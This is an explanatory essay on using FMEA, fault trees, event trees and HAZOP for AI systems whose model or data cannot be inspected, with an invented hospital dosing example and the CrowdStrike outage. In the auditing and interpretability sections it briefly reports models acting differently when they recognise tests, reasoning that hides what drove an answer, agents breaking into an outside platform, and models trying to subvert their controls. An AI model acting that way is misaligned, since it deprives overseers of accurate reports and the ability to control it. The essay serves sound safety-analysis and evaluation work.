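# Step-by-step failure analysis of AI systems whose internals cannot be inspected

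## How a failure chain is written down

Failure analysis is the part of safety engineering in which analysts try to work out how a system could cause an accident before one happens. They divide the system into parts, consider how each might fail, and trace the consequences from part to part until they reach either a safeguard that stops the failure or a person who gets hurt. A failure chain is a sequence of events, each making the next possible, that ends in harm. Engineers developed the main methods for missiles, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, whose designs analysts could examine. Analysts often can't do this for a product that relies on an AI model, because the company that trained the model keeps its workings private, and the suppliers of the data it reads may do the same. Whether the methods still work for such products depends on what they assume, and the easiest way to find out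 is to apply them to a case.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes safety engineering as centered on an exhaustive search for the harms a system could cause, followed by an assessment of each harm's severity and probability, which together make up the risk. Designers then change the system until the risk falls below a level that society will tolerate. They often divide the tolerable risk among the subsystems.

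The search produces a set of scenarios. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says each scenario should name the event that starts the failure chain and the conditions that had to hold beforehand, list the intermediate events in causal order, mark the points where a safeguard might work or fail, and state the final harm.

### The parts of an AI system, and an invented hospital

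On its own, a language model does little more than take in text and produce text. In a working product, a surrounding program assembles the model's input and decides what happens to its output. The model can trigger tools, which are functions such as a database lookup. Data stores hold the records that the program and the tools fetch. Software filters block or flag anything that breaks a rule, and human reviewers may accept or reject the final result.

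A failure can start in any of these parts. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists fifteen ways that language model applications go wrong. Several arise at least partly outside the model, such as a call to the wrong tool or "version drift", in which an update changes how the product behaves. The list of parts should include people too. The National Academies committee points out that humans both create and prevent harm, and that a person controlling a system can lose track of the situation, miss a warning sign and take the wrong action.

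This example and all its numbers are invented. A hospital uses an assistant to draft medication lists for newly admitted patients. The assistant's program sends the patient's record to a vendor's language model, which looks up doses in a drug database that an outside supplier maintains. A dose checker, a program with fixed rules, compares each drafted dose with the maximum in the same database. A pharmacist then approves the list or sends it back.

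The vendor does not disclose the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The supplier does not disclose the data schema, which defines the database's fields, types, units and permitted values. The model and the database are therefore closed components, meaning that the hospital's analysts can observe their inputs and outputs but not their internal workings. One failure chain through this system runs as follows.

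1. In a routine update, the supplier changes the unit field for one group of drugs from "mg per day" to "mg per dose" and leaves the numbers as they were.
2. A patient takes one of these drugs three times a day. The database used to give 300 mg per day, which meant 100 mg each time. It now gives 300 mg per dose, and the draft lists 300 mg three times a day.
3. The dose checker looks up the maximum, which used to be 400 mg per day and now reads 400 mg per dose. Since 300 is less than 400, the draft passes.
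4. The pharmacist sees an ordinary-looking dose with a green tick beside it and approves the list.
5. The patient receives 900 mg a day where 300 was right, and is harmed.

Hardly anything here broke in the everyday sense. The model copied the record faithfully and the checker applied its rule correctly.

### The FMEA table

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table with a row for each failure mode, which is a particular way a part can fail. Each row traces the effects of that failure forward. The engineering firm DSI International (2017) dates the formal method to the aerospace industry of the early 1960s. The Society of Automotive Engineers published a procedure in 1967, a US military standard followed in 1974, and Ford published on the method in 1988.

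The US Department of Defense's revised military standard, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), shows what goes into a row. The analyst enters the item, its function, the failure mode and its likely causes, and the mission phase in which the failure occurs. Three separate entries describe the effects on the item itself, on the next level up, and on the whole system. Further columns record how an operator would notice the failure, what might compensate for it, and its severity class, from I (catastrophic, meaning death or the loss of the weapon system) to IV (minor). To help analysts think of failure modes, the standard prompts them to consider whether the item could operate too early, fail to start or stop when it should, work intermittently, lose its output, or deliver a degraded one.

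Many later versions add three scores, commonly from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how unlikely people are to notice it in time). Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number, which Touzet and colleagues describe as a way to decide which failures deserve attention first. Three rows for the hospital might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | End effect | How staff would notice | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
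|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug database | Unit field changes, numbers do not | Overdose | Pharmacist doubts the dose | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| Language model | Draft leaves out a drug in the patient's record | Missed treatment | Pharmacist compares list with record | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 |
| Dose checker | Stops responding | Delay | Error message on screen | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

The ranking is fragile because the scores are judgements rather than measurements, and so are their products. An analyst who trusted the pharmacist more could give the first row a detection score of 3, which would lower its product from 162 to 54, well below the product for the missed drug.

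When failure data exist, the military standard uses a more demanding measure, the criticality number, which for each failure mode is β × α × λ × t. β is the probability that the failure, if it occurs, leads to the stated loss, α is the share of the part's failures that take this form, λ is the part's failure rate, and t is the operating time. Without such data, analysts use five levels of likelihood, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely".

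NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives a small example of how knowing the ways a component tends to fail can improve a risk estimate. Two amplifiers work side by side, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If every failure brought the system down, the chance of losing it would be about 2 in 1,000. But experience with this type of amplifier indicates that 90% of failures are of the "open" kind, which do no damage as long as the other amplifier works. Another 5% are short circuits, which always bring the system down, and the analysts assume that the remaining 5% do too. Counting only these last two groups, a tenth of all failures, lowers the estimate to 2 in 10,000.

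FMEA is limited in the hospital case because the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system, although the standard calls for considering a second failure where nobody could detect the first. Someone filling in the database row might therefore list the dose checker under "compensating provisions", since the checker is working properly. But the checker reads the same altered record, so it can't compensate for the failure, and nothing in a row-by-row table requires the analyst to notice this. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that the work can turn into filling out forms.

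The 1980 standard also explicitly excludes software. The Department of Defense's document is now withdrawn, but the method is still in use, and NASA (2024) published a new handbook on it for Goddard Space Flight Center missions.

### The fault tree

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event. The analyst puts the event at the top of a diagram and traces the combinations of causes that would produce it. The technique came out of US aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that analysts drew only three trees for the Minuteman missile (for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch) and found that these gave a complete overview of a complicated system.

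Logic gates join the events. The event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen. The events at the bottom are called basic events, and the analyst does not break them down further.

Suppose the top event is "a wrong dose reaches the patient". Three things must come together under an AND gate: the draft is wrong, the checker passes it, and the pharmacist approves it. Call the pharmacist's approval P. The draft can be wrong because the supplier changed the unit field (U) or because the model made a mistake with correct data (M). The checker can pass a wrong draft because the unit field changed (U again) or because the checker has a gap in its own rules (K). If multiplication stands for AND and addition for OR, the tree reads:

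Top event = (U + M) × (U + K) × P

Multiplying out the first two brackets gives U, U × K, M × U and M × K. The middle two terms add nothing, since U is enough by itself. What remains is:

Top event = (U × P) + (M × K × P)

Each term is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of basic events that produces the top event. In the second term, which covers an ordinary mistake by the model, the draft, the checker and the pharmacist must all go wrong, as the hospital's diagram of its safeguards suggests. For the unit change, two events are enough, and only the pharmacist can still stop the error. The analyst found this without using probabilities, whereas finding it with the FMEA table depended on luck.

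The analyst did need to know that the draft and the checker depend on the same field. If the hospital had bought the checker as a sealed product, with no information about where its maximum doses come from, an analyst could easily have put two separate database faults in the tree. The algebra would then have produced a longer cut set, making the failure look less likely than it is.

The NASA handbook cautions that a fault tree covers only the causes of its own top event, and only those the analyst considers realistic. The tree's events are also binary, such as a valve opening or not opening, and the handbook acknowledges that a valve that opens halfway is difficult to model. A drafted medication list can be wrong to varying degrees, so the analyst has to decide how wrong it must be to count as a failure.

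### The event tree and probabilistic risk assessment

An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches at each safeguard into one path where it works and one where it fails. Event trees became widely known through the first nuclear risk study, in the 1970s. A review group then urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of fault and event trees, and the NRC published its *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981.

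For the hospital, the initiating event is the change in the unit field. At the first branch, either the model flags the odd value or the draft carries the wrong dose. At the second, the checker either stops the draft or passes it. At the third, the pharmacist either sends the list back or approves it. A success at any branch ends the sequence safely, so the tree has four endings, and the failure chain is the path on which every safeguard fails.

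The diagram leads naturally to a calculation:

Frequency of harm = frequency of the unit change × P(wrong draft, given the change) × P(checker passes it, given the change and the wrong draft) × P(pharmacist approves, given all of that) × P(harm, given all of that)

The word "given" matters because a pharmacist who has learned to trust the green tick may catch fewer errors when the tick is there. The probability in the formula should therefore be the pharmacist's error rate on wrong drafts with a tick beside them, rather than their average error rate.

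Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses fault trees and event trees to calculate how often an accident is expected. The event tree sets out the accident sequences. If a step has its own failure data and does not depend on the other steps, the analyst takes its probability directly from the data. For more complicated steps, the analyst usually builds a fault tree and works down to events for which data exist. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a PRA for something like the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and draw on hundreds of fault trees.

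NASA relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Early in the Apollo project, someone had calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home, and the answer was unacceptably low. According to the same handbook, that result discouraged the agency from making more such calculations. The nuclear industry adopted PRA earlier, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

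### HAZOP

The three methods so far all need somebody to think of a failure first. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a way to get a group to think of more failures. It comes from ICI, a British chemical company, where a team of three met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a new phenol plant, according to the Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016). *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) dates that study to 1964 and the first trial of the finished method to 1968. HAZOP spread through the chemical industry after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974.

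The team takes the design one section at a time and writes down what that section is meant to do. It then combines a parameter, such as flow or pressure, with a guideword, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", to suggest a deviation from the plan. For every credible deviation, the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and recommendations. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, works through the example of a ship refuelling at sea. For "no flow", the team identifies a closed valve, a pump running dry and a possible leak, and recommends a cut-out for the pump. For "reverse flow", it identifies fuel siphoning back when a sailor disconnects the hose, and recommends a non-return valve.

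In the hospital, the flow is information, such as the dose record sent from the supplier's database to the assistant. "No" suggests a drug that is missing from the database, and "More" suggests a number that is too high. "Other than", which covers cases where something different from what was intended arrives, suggests a number in an unexpected unit, and this is where the failure chain starts. If the team then applied "Other than" to the record sent to the checker, it would write the same line again and have a fair chance of noticing the repetition.

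The hospital's team could also overlook a possible failure. Crawley, who has helped write the industry's guides to the method, describes facilitators who recite combinations in a staccato manner, teams that apply every guideword even where the result is meaningless, and mental fatigue that can set in within five minutes. According to ASEMS Online, HAZOP also concentrates on single failures and requires detailed design information that is often not available. Without the database schema, the hospital's team does not know how many unit fields there are or which values they may take. It can guess that a unit might change, but it cannot try the guideword on each field.

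### Five premises

Some researchers already propose these methods for AI. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists FMEA and HAZOP among strategies for systems that use language models, and Touzet and colleagues sketch fault trees, event trees and FMEA entries for AI risks. The methods differ in direction and in what the analyst has to do, but a full analysis that produces a number depends on five premises, any of which could be false for a given system.

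Dividing a system into parts assumes that analysts can describe each part by its inputs and outputs, and that these descriptions still hold when the parts run together. Analysts can test this by changing one part and checking whether their descriptions of the others still hold. The assumption is open to question. In one of their FMEA examples, Touzet and colleagues list as the component an AI system's "alignment mechanism", such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. This process shaped the whole model, and it is hard to see how analysts could separate it from the rest. Supporters of STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts, question whether an analysis should start from components at all.

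Analysts can list each part's failure modes, or at least all those that matter. The length of the list is weak evidence that it is complete. Later experience tests it, since any serious incident that starts with an unlisted failure mode counts against the list.

The analyst must be able to *trace* each failure to its effects. For a changed unit field, this means predicting what the model will write, what the checker will do with it and what the pharmacist will see. The hospital can check some of these predictions by feeding altered records to a test copy of the assistant and comparing the drafts with them. It would have to repeat the test many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

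Analysts can *estimate* the probability of each step, given the steps before it, from evidence that a second analyst could examine. The amplifier figures would qualify if the records behind them exist. Two teams can test an estimate by working on the same step separately and comparing their results. If there is time, comparing the estimates with what then happens is a better test.

Finally, they can *combine* the separate probabilities into one figure for the whole chain. This figure is valid only if the steps fail together about as often as the arithmetic predicts. Suppose the hospital measures how often the model drafts a wrong dose and how often the checker misses one over an ordinary year, then multiplies the two rates. If the supplier didn't change the unit field that year, the result won't account for a change that causes both to fail at once.

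## What cannot be inspected, and what line-by-line review misses

The hospital's two closed components, the drug database and the language model, are closed in different ways. An analyst could understand the database's schema in an afternoon if the supplier shared it. The model's weights are many billions of numbers, and even if the vendor shared them, they would hardly help the analyst know what the model writes when a unit changes.

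An analyst may be unable to inspect part of a system because someone withholds it, because nobody can understand it, or because it changes after the inspection. Negotiation or law can give the analyst access to a withheld part, but only research can make an unintelligible part understandable. A part that keeps changing needs repeated checks.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withholds some information even from evaluators to whom it gives extensive access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, in October 2026 six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company still kept its model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information from them. Anthropic's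 engineers know the architecture, so only the company's decision, which it could reverse, prevents METR from inspecting it.

A model can be unintelligible even to people who have full access to it. Suppose the hospital replaced the vendor's model with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy. The hospital's analysts could run the model on their own computers, record every intermediate number and keep the version fixed. They still couldn't point to the place in the weights file that determines what happens to "mg per dose".

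Evaluators commonly have to deal with parts of a system that change after inspection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that model providers sometimes substitute weaker or compressed models when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone, and that updates in the middle of an evaluation invalidate the earlier results. An audit report may therefore accurately describe a model that is replaced soon after the audit ends.

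The vendor's model in the hospital example has all three problems. The drug database has only two. Its supplier withholds the schema and can change it, but anyone who obtained the schema could understand it.

### Levels of access

The usual terms for what an auditor can see come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI models and adds a new category.

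- **Black-box access** lets auditors choose inputs, send them to the system and analyse what comes back.
- **Grey-box access** adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input.
- **White-box access** covers the whole model, including weights, activations and gradients (numbers that show how the result would shift if a weight changed slightly). Auditors can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further.
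- **Outside-the-box access** covers material about the model, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

An auditor can have outside-the-box access without access to the internals, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the weights but cannot copy them. This addresses developers' main worry, which is theft.

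Researchers define these access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. An audit report is therefore more useful if it lists what the auditors could do instead of giving only the label.

The table applies these levels to the hospital, assuming that its own programmers wrote the assistant's program. The auditor column describes usual practice for a firm that examines the model.

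| What there is to see | Model developer | Outside auditor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers to chosen inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model's written reasoning | Yes | Rarely | Whatever the vendor shows |
| Weights and activations | Yes | Almost never | No |
| Training data and internal test results | Yes | Rarely | Published summaries |
| Updates to the model in service | Yes | If told | If told |
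| Code and logs of the assistant's program | No | No | Yes |
| Schema of the drug database | No | No | No |
| What the pharmacist approves or corrects | No | No | Yes |

No column is complete. The developer could in principle watch every number inside the model while it drafts a list, but never sees the database change or the pharmacist's decision. The hospital sees both ends of the failure chain but not the middle. Only the supplier, which has no column, can read the schema, and it may not know that a language model uses its data.

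### What outside auditors get in practice

Brundage and colleagues, describing practice up to December 2025, say that outside evaluators of leading AI models usually get black-box access through an API, the interface through which other programs send text to the model. This shows them about as much of the model as a paying customer sees. They rarely if ever receive training data, internals or basic documentation on training and deployment. They seldom have more than a few weeks, and companies often update their systems afterwards without inviting them back. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are well placed to know how much access evaluators get, but they also stand to gain from wider access.

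The same paper proposes four assurance levels so that readers know how far to trust an audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks with API access and some non-public information, and largely take the company's statements at face value. The paper roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, which takes months, auditors get grey-box access, interview staff, reproduce some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Auditors get white-box access to all models only at the third level, which the paper said might be feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon. The fourth is meant to catch deception even by a company that takes every opportunity to cheat.

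In September 2026 two of the largest developers promised outside evaluators more access than is usual. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators permanently. They would have the same access as its risk assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

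The later agreements contain more conditions. CNA reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, one of the four, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo's title supports him to some extent, since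 it describes the work as a pilot towards embedded evaluations.

These arrangements can reveal problems that API testing cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator working inside the company during training at least has a chance of catching such a problem. Apollo would be one of those evaluators, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

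In the European Union, access no longer depends entirely on the provider's goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents it has requested are not enough to establish whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a provider that refuses. The article does not mention weights, which are more informative than a language model's source code, though "further appropriate technical means" may be broad enough to include them.

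The hospital gains little directly from any of this. It can read what METR, Apollo or the Commission publishes, but it has no reason to expect those publications to cover medication units.

### Black-box tests and the real system

The standard argument against relying on black-box access comes from Casper and colleagues. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

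Their objection about components bears most directly on failure analysis. Outsiders can't study an input or output filter separately from the model. Suppose the hospital tests the assistant with altered records, and the assistant flags every suspicious unit. The model may have noticed the units, or the vendor's filter may have caught them after the model missed them. A fault tree would represent these two cases differently. If the filter caught them, a single update to it could remove the protection, and the analyst could not have learned of that risk from the test results.

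Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box evidence, arguing mainly that auditors can definitively attribute it to the system, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. An auditor can learn what the developer meant to build by reading the training documents, but feeding the assistant 200 altered records and getting 30 wrong drafts back shows how the assistant itself behaves, including the effects of its filters, settings and quirks. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, cost less than the alternatives and still work after the developer changes the training method.

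The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Cen and Alur ask for black-box access as a minimum and accept that it is not always sufficient, since it can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They disagree with Casper and colleagues about how much more access to ask for. They think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because auditors who need a procedure that works for many systems cannot tailor it to each one.

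Cen and Alur are right that the hospital should test the whole assistant first, because that is the most direct way to find out whether it gives wrong doses, although some models behave differently when they recognise a test. But the results apply only to the system as it was on the day of the test. Brundage and colleagues list changes that can alter a product's behaviour while the model stays the same, including new instructions to the model, a relaxed filter, a different source of retrieved data or a rule that sends some users to another model. After any of these changes, last month's 200 records describe an earlier version of the system, and a customer with black-box access may not know that it has changed.

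### Why weights have no lines to review

Code review works because somebody wrote each line for a reason. For example, the hospital's dose checker might contain the line "reject the draft if dose > maximum". A reviewer can read it, ask what happens when the maximum is missing, and look for the answer in the next few lines.

Reviewers can also read a language model's program. It turns the input into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and applies a few fixed functions. The output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program is short compared with the file of weights, and it could be identical in a model that gets doses right and one that gets them wrong.

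The difference would be in the weights, which nobody writes. Developers start with random values and run text through the model. A training program compares the model's prediction of the next piece of text with the actual text, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

Fitted numbers aren't always unreadable. Suppose the hospital had trained its dose checker on past decisions instead of writing a rule, and that the checker rejects a draft when

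a × dose + b × maximum + c > 0

If training gives a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, the formula becomes dose − maximum > 0, which is the same as the written rule. If training instead gives a = 1, b = −0.9 and c = −20, the checker rejects doses above 0.9 × maximum + 20. For a drug with a maximum of 400 mg, it rejects anything over 380 mg, which is only a nuisance. For a drug with a maximum of 100 mg, it accepts overdoses of up to 110 mg. A reviewer could find this error with a little algebra, even though none of the three numbers is wrong by itself.

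The model has billions of weights arranged in layers, too many for anyone to work through the algebra by hand. It uses many of the same weights for medication lists, poems and tax questions, so an analyst can't isolate the part that handles doses and examine it separately. When the assistant's program changes, a reviewer can read just the lines that differ. Comparing versions of the model doesn't help much, because further training can shift almost every weight by a tiny amount, and a list of the differences doesn't show which behaviour changed.

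Reviewers should still read the surrounding program, because it contains plenty of ordinary bugs. It determines what the model receives, which tools the model can trigger, and what happens when a lookup fails. Reviewers can also read the instructions the program sends with each request, such as "always state the unit of every dose", but whether the model follows them depends on its weights.

### What interpretability research can read

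Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a stand-in for parts of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features influenced one another on the way to an answer. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". They then replaced the Texas features with those for California in the model itself, and the answer changed to "Sacramento", which shows that the features helped cause the answer.

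They also tried a medical case. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, the model internally represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, before it suggested what else to ask her. In the hospital example, a similar analysis might show whether the assistant represents "per day" and "per dose" as different things when it drafts a list.

A safety analyst would need much more than that. The researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they explained only part of the computation on a single prompt, and tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours. A medication record is longer, and the hospital admits new patients every day. Tracing individual prompts can reveal a mechanism but can't rule out others, because showing that a failure mode is absent requires a claim about every record that might arrive, including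 those with units nobody has thought of.

The methods also need white-box access, which few outsiders have. Brundage and colleagues place comprehensive interpretability work at their third assurance level, which they didn't expect to be feasible before 2027. There has been some progress since. In November 2026 OpenAI signed up four assessors, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability.

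Reading what the model writes is much easier. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An assistant that writes "the unit is now per dose, so I multiply by three" gives the analyst a useful clue. But this reasoning is output like any other, and it can leave out how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows why analysts shouldn't treat a plausible explanation as a record of what happened.

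Outsiders often can't read a model's full reasoning. Brundage and colleagues say that the few arrangements that share it tend to provide a fixed set of examples rather than the reasoning for each query. Apollo will spend its four months at OpenAI looking for models that try to subvert their own controls, and one of its research questions is whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable at all.

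### Data that change their meaning

The changed unit that starts the hospital's failure chain is only one of the ways in which a supplier's data can go wrong.

Suppose the supplier renames the field "max_dose" to "maximum_dose". The dose checker still looks for the old name and gets an empty value. In some programming languages, comparing a number with an empty value gives "false" instead of an error, so the rule "reject the draft if dose > maximum" never rejects anything. The language model reads the record as text and may still interpret the renamed field correctly. The drafts then keep looking normal, so no visible errors reveal the problem.

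Missing values cause trouble when a database represents them with ordinary numbers. If the supplier enters 0 for an unknown maximum dose, the checker rejects every dose of that drug and somebody soon complains. Nobody complains if the supplier enters 999, because the checker then passes nearly every dose.

Truncation is harder to see. Suppose a note in the database reads "Maximum 400 mg per day. Halve the dose in patients with kidney disease." A new version of the database allows only 40 characters in that field, so the first sentence survives and most of the second is lost. If a cut falls just after a full stop, there isn't even a broken word to show that text is missing. A database can also truncate a list by returning only the first 50 entries without a warning.

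In all of these cases the hospital's own code stays the same, so someone reviewing each code change has nothing to examine. The fault is a mismatch between the code and the data, and only the supplier has the document that describes the data.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a data update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. The update was for CrowdStrike's sensor, a program that monitors customers' machines for signs of an attack. The sensor uses AI models, but the update did not involve them. It consisted of patterns for the sensor to look for, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that these are configuration data, not code.

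CrowdStrike's account, with dates from CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), can be written as a failure chain.

1. In February 2024 the company releases a sensor with a new type of pattern. The file that defines this type lists 21 input fields. The sensor's code supplies only 20 values.
2. The company tests the new type. In the automated tests, every pattern has a wildcard in field 21, meaning that anything at all counts as a match, so the missing value causes no fault.
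3. Between 5 March and 24 April the company sends out four updates that use the new type. They all work, because they have wildcards in field 21 too.
4. On 19 July it sends out an update with a real criterion in field 21. A program called the Content Validator checks the update first and passes it, since the validator also works on the basis of 21 inputs.
5. The sensor tries to read the 21st value in a list of 20. It reads memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashes.

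The summary describes the mismatch the other way round, with the sensor expecting 20 fields and the update providing 21. The two descriptions are consistent because the update contained 21 criteria and the sensor had 20 values to compare with them.

CrowdStrike's engineers could read everything involved, including the sensor's code, the definitions file, the validator and the updates, yet the mismatch survived five months of testing and use. A careful line-by-line review might have caught part of the problem, because the sensor read from a list without checking its length. But to find the mismatch, reviewers had to compare the definitions file with the code, since each looked fine alone. The validator was like the hospital's dose checker because it checked the update against the same wrong description that the people who wrote the update had used.

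The customers were much worse off, because they couldn't see the definitions or the code, and four successful updates had given them no reason to worry. After the outage, CrowdStrike began checking the number of fields when it builds the sensor and the length of the list when the sensor runs, and it added tests that put a real criterion in each field. It also began to release updates in stages. The only changes customers could act on themselves were the new release notes and more control over when and where to install updates.

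### Checks that work without the schema

The hospital can monitor its data without knowing how the supplier defines them. In a contract test, its programmers list what their own program relies on (the field "max_dose" exists, it contains a number, the unit for this drug is "mg per day") and automatically compare every update with the list. They can work out the list from past records. A range check rejects values outside plausible limits. In a known-answer query, the pharmacists look up the correct doses of some drugs in a separate reference and regularly check whether the database gives the same doses.

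| Change in the database | Contract test | Range check | Known-answer query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field renamed | Catches it | Catches it if an empty value counts as a failure | Catches it |
| Unit changed, numbers the same | Catches it if the list gives the unit for each drug | Misses it | Catches it if the sample includes an affected drug and compares units |
| Unknown maximum entered as 999 | Misses it | Catches it if the limit is below 999 | Catches it if the sample includes that drug |
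| Note cut short | Catches it if the list includes a minimum length | Misses it | Catches it if the sample includes that note in full |

The range check misses the change that harms the patient because the dose is still 300 and the maximum is still 400, both plausible numbers. The hospital can improve the check by converting both to daily totals before comparing them. The draft's 300 mg three times a day comes to 900 mg, which exceeds the 400 mg daily maximum in a separate reference. The improved check catches the error only because its limit does not come from the supplier's database.

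Known-answer queries can reveal a fault only if the sample includes a case it affects. If the unit change affects 2% of the drugs in the database and the pharmacists have picked 50 at random, the chance that at least one of them is affected is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 150 drugs it rises to about 95%. Choosing at least one drug from every group would take less work and would guarantee a hit if the supplier changes whole groups at a time, as in the example. CrowdStrike's automated tests missed a fault because of their sample. The company chose 12 cases to represent normal use, and all 12 had the same harmless value in the field that mattered.

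A change notice takes the least work for the hospital, since the supplier does it. The purchase contract can require advance warning of any change to fields, units or permitted values, and a trial copy of the new data. This works when the supplier knows it has changed something. A notice wouldn't have helped CrowdStrike's customers in February 2024, because the company itself believed that the sensor supplied 21 values.

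The same checks apply to the language model, with some adjustments. The hospital can ask the vendor to keep it on a fixed version and to announce updates. It can also run a set of invented patient records through the assistant every night, several times each because the answers vary, and look for a shift in the results. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks APIs for changes in a model's "fingerprint". If the fingerprint changed, the hospital would know that the vendor had replaced or altered something, but staff would have to rerun the invented records to find out whether the doses were still right.

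## Analysing a system around a part that cannot be opened

The first of the five premises is that analysts can divide a system into parts and describe each one by its inputs and outputs. The hospital's analysts can read the assistant's program and the dose checker, and so can describe both in as much detail as they like. They know only the inputs, outputs and intended function of the vendor's language model and the drug database, but one kind of FMEA requires no more than that.

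### Piece-part and functional FMEA

An FMEA can start from what a system is made of or from what it does. The most detailed FMEA based on a system's parts has a row for every resistor, valve and switch. Engineers commonly call this a piece-part FMEA, according to *FMEA Types*, a manual from the software company PTC. It works because engineers know how such parts tend to fail. SAE's *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001) has analysts derive failure modes from the type of component, as with the "open" failures and short circuits of the amplifiers in NASA's example.

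A functional FMEA has a row for each way a part could fail to do its job, which might be to return the maximum dose of a drug. The analyst doesn't need to know how the part does that job. The Department of Defense's 1980 standard requires analysts to state before they start whether they will take the hardware approach, the functional approach or a combination. According to the UK Safety and Reliability Society's guidance, *R&M Failure Modes, Effects (and Criticality) Analyses (FMEA/FMECA)*, the choice depends largely on how complex the design is and how much design data the analyst has.

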